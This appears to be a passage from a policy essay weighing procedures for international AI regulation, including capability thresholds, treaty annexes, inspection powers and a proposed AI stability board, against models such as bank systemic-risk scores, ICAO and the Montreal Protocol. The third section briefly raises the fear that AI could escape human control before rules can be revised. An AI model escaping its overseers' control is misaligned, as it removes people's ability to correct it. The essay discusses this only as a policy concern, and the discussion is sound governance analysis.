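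It would find the threshold harder. Citing Reuters, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Experts are better placed than a plenary to design the test, but governments and companies still have to decide how much risk to accept.

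Bank regulators had no agreed measure of danger either. In 2011 they settled on a score to identify banks whose failure would threaten the whole system. It gives equal weight to size, links to other banks, complexity, cross-border business and how hard the bank would be to replace, and supervisors can depart from the result for good reason. Kaplan's combination of measures is closer to this score than to a single limit. The bank score is put to a less demanding use, though, because it determines which banks must hold more capital, while an AI limit could determine whether a company may build its next model.

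### A new procedure or an old one

The case for a new procedure rests mainly on verification and timing. Older regulators could usually revise a rule after an accident, but some people fear that a loss of control over AI would leave no chance to revise anything. They want someone to have the power to halt work before a dangerous model exists. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. None of the four older bodies can order a company to stop a research project. A body that could would need inspectors inside companies, access to secret results and authority to decide within weeks.

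The other view is that governments could put most of this into a founding agreement and then use familiar procedures. For example, a treaty could require independent testing above certain thresholds and leave the thresholds and tests to an annex. A council elected by the parties could amend the annex by a two-thirds vote, with 90 days for objections and a public register of differences. The council could have a faster procedure for emergencies, as ICAO does for dangerous goods. The treaty could also give inspectors access to companies, which would be a new power for the council but would not require a new voting procedure.

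The second view seems stronger on how to change rules. The EU already has a quick procedure for changing its compute threshold but lacks a new number worth adopting. The first view is stronger on what the founding agreement must contain, since none of the four regimes offers a ready model for inspecting unreleased AI systems.

Neither procedure would produce the founding agreement. The older regimes did not need every power at the start. ICAO, for example, worked for more than twenty years before the Soviet Union joined in 1970. But these regimes gave outsiders a reason to join or at least comply. Parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and port inspectors can detain an unsafe ship even if its flag state never joined the relevant convention. Conditions on market access could do the same for AI, but they would have little effect on a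 model that a state builds for its own use.

Canada's proposed AI stability board would avoid the need for a treaty by copying the Financial Stability Board. That board began in 2009 with the backing of the G20's leaders, after a financial crisis had already cost their governments a great deal of money. If the new board also made decisions by consensus, the United States, as a member, could block its standards.
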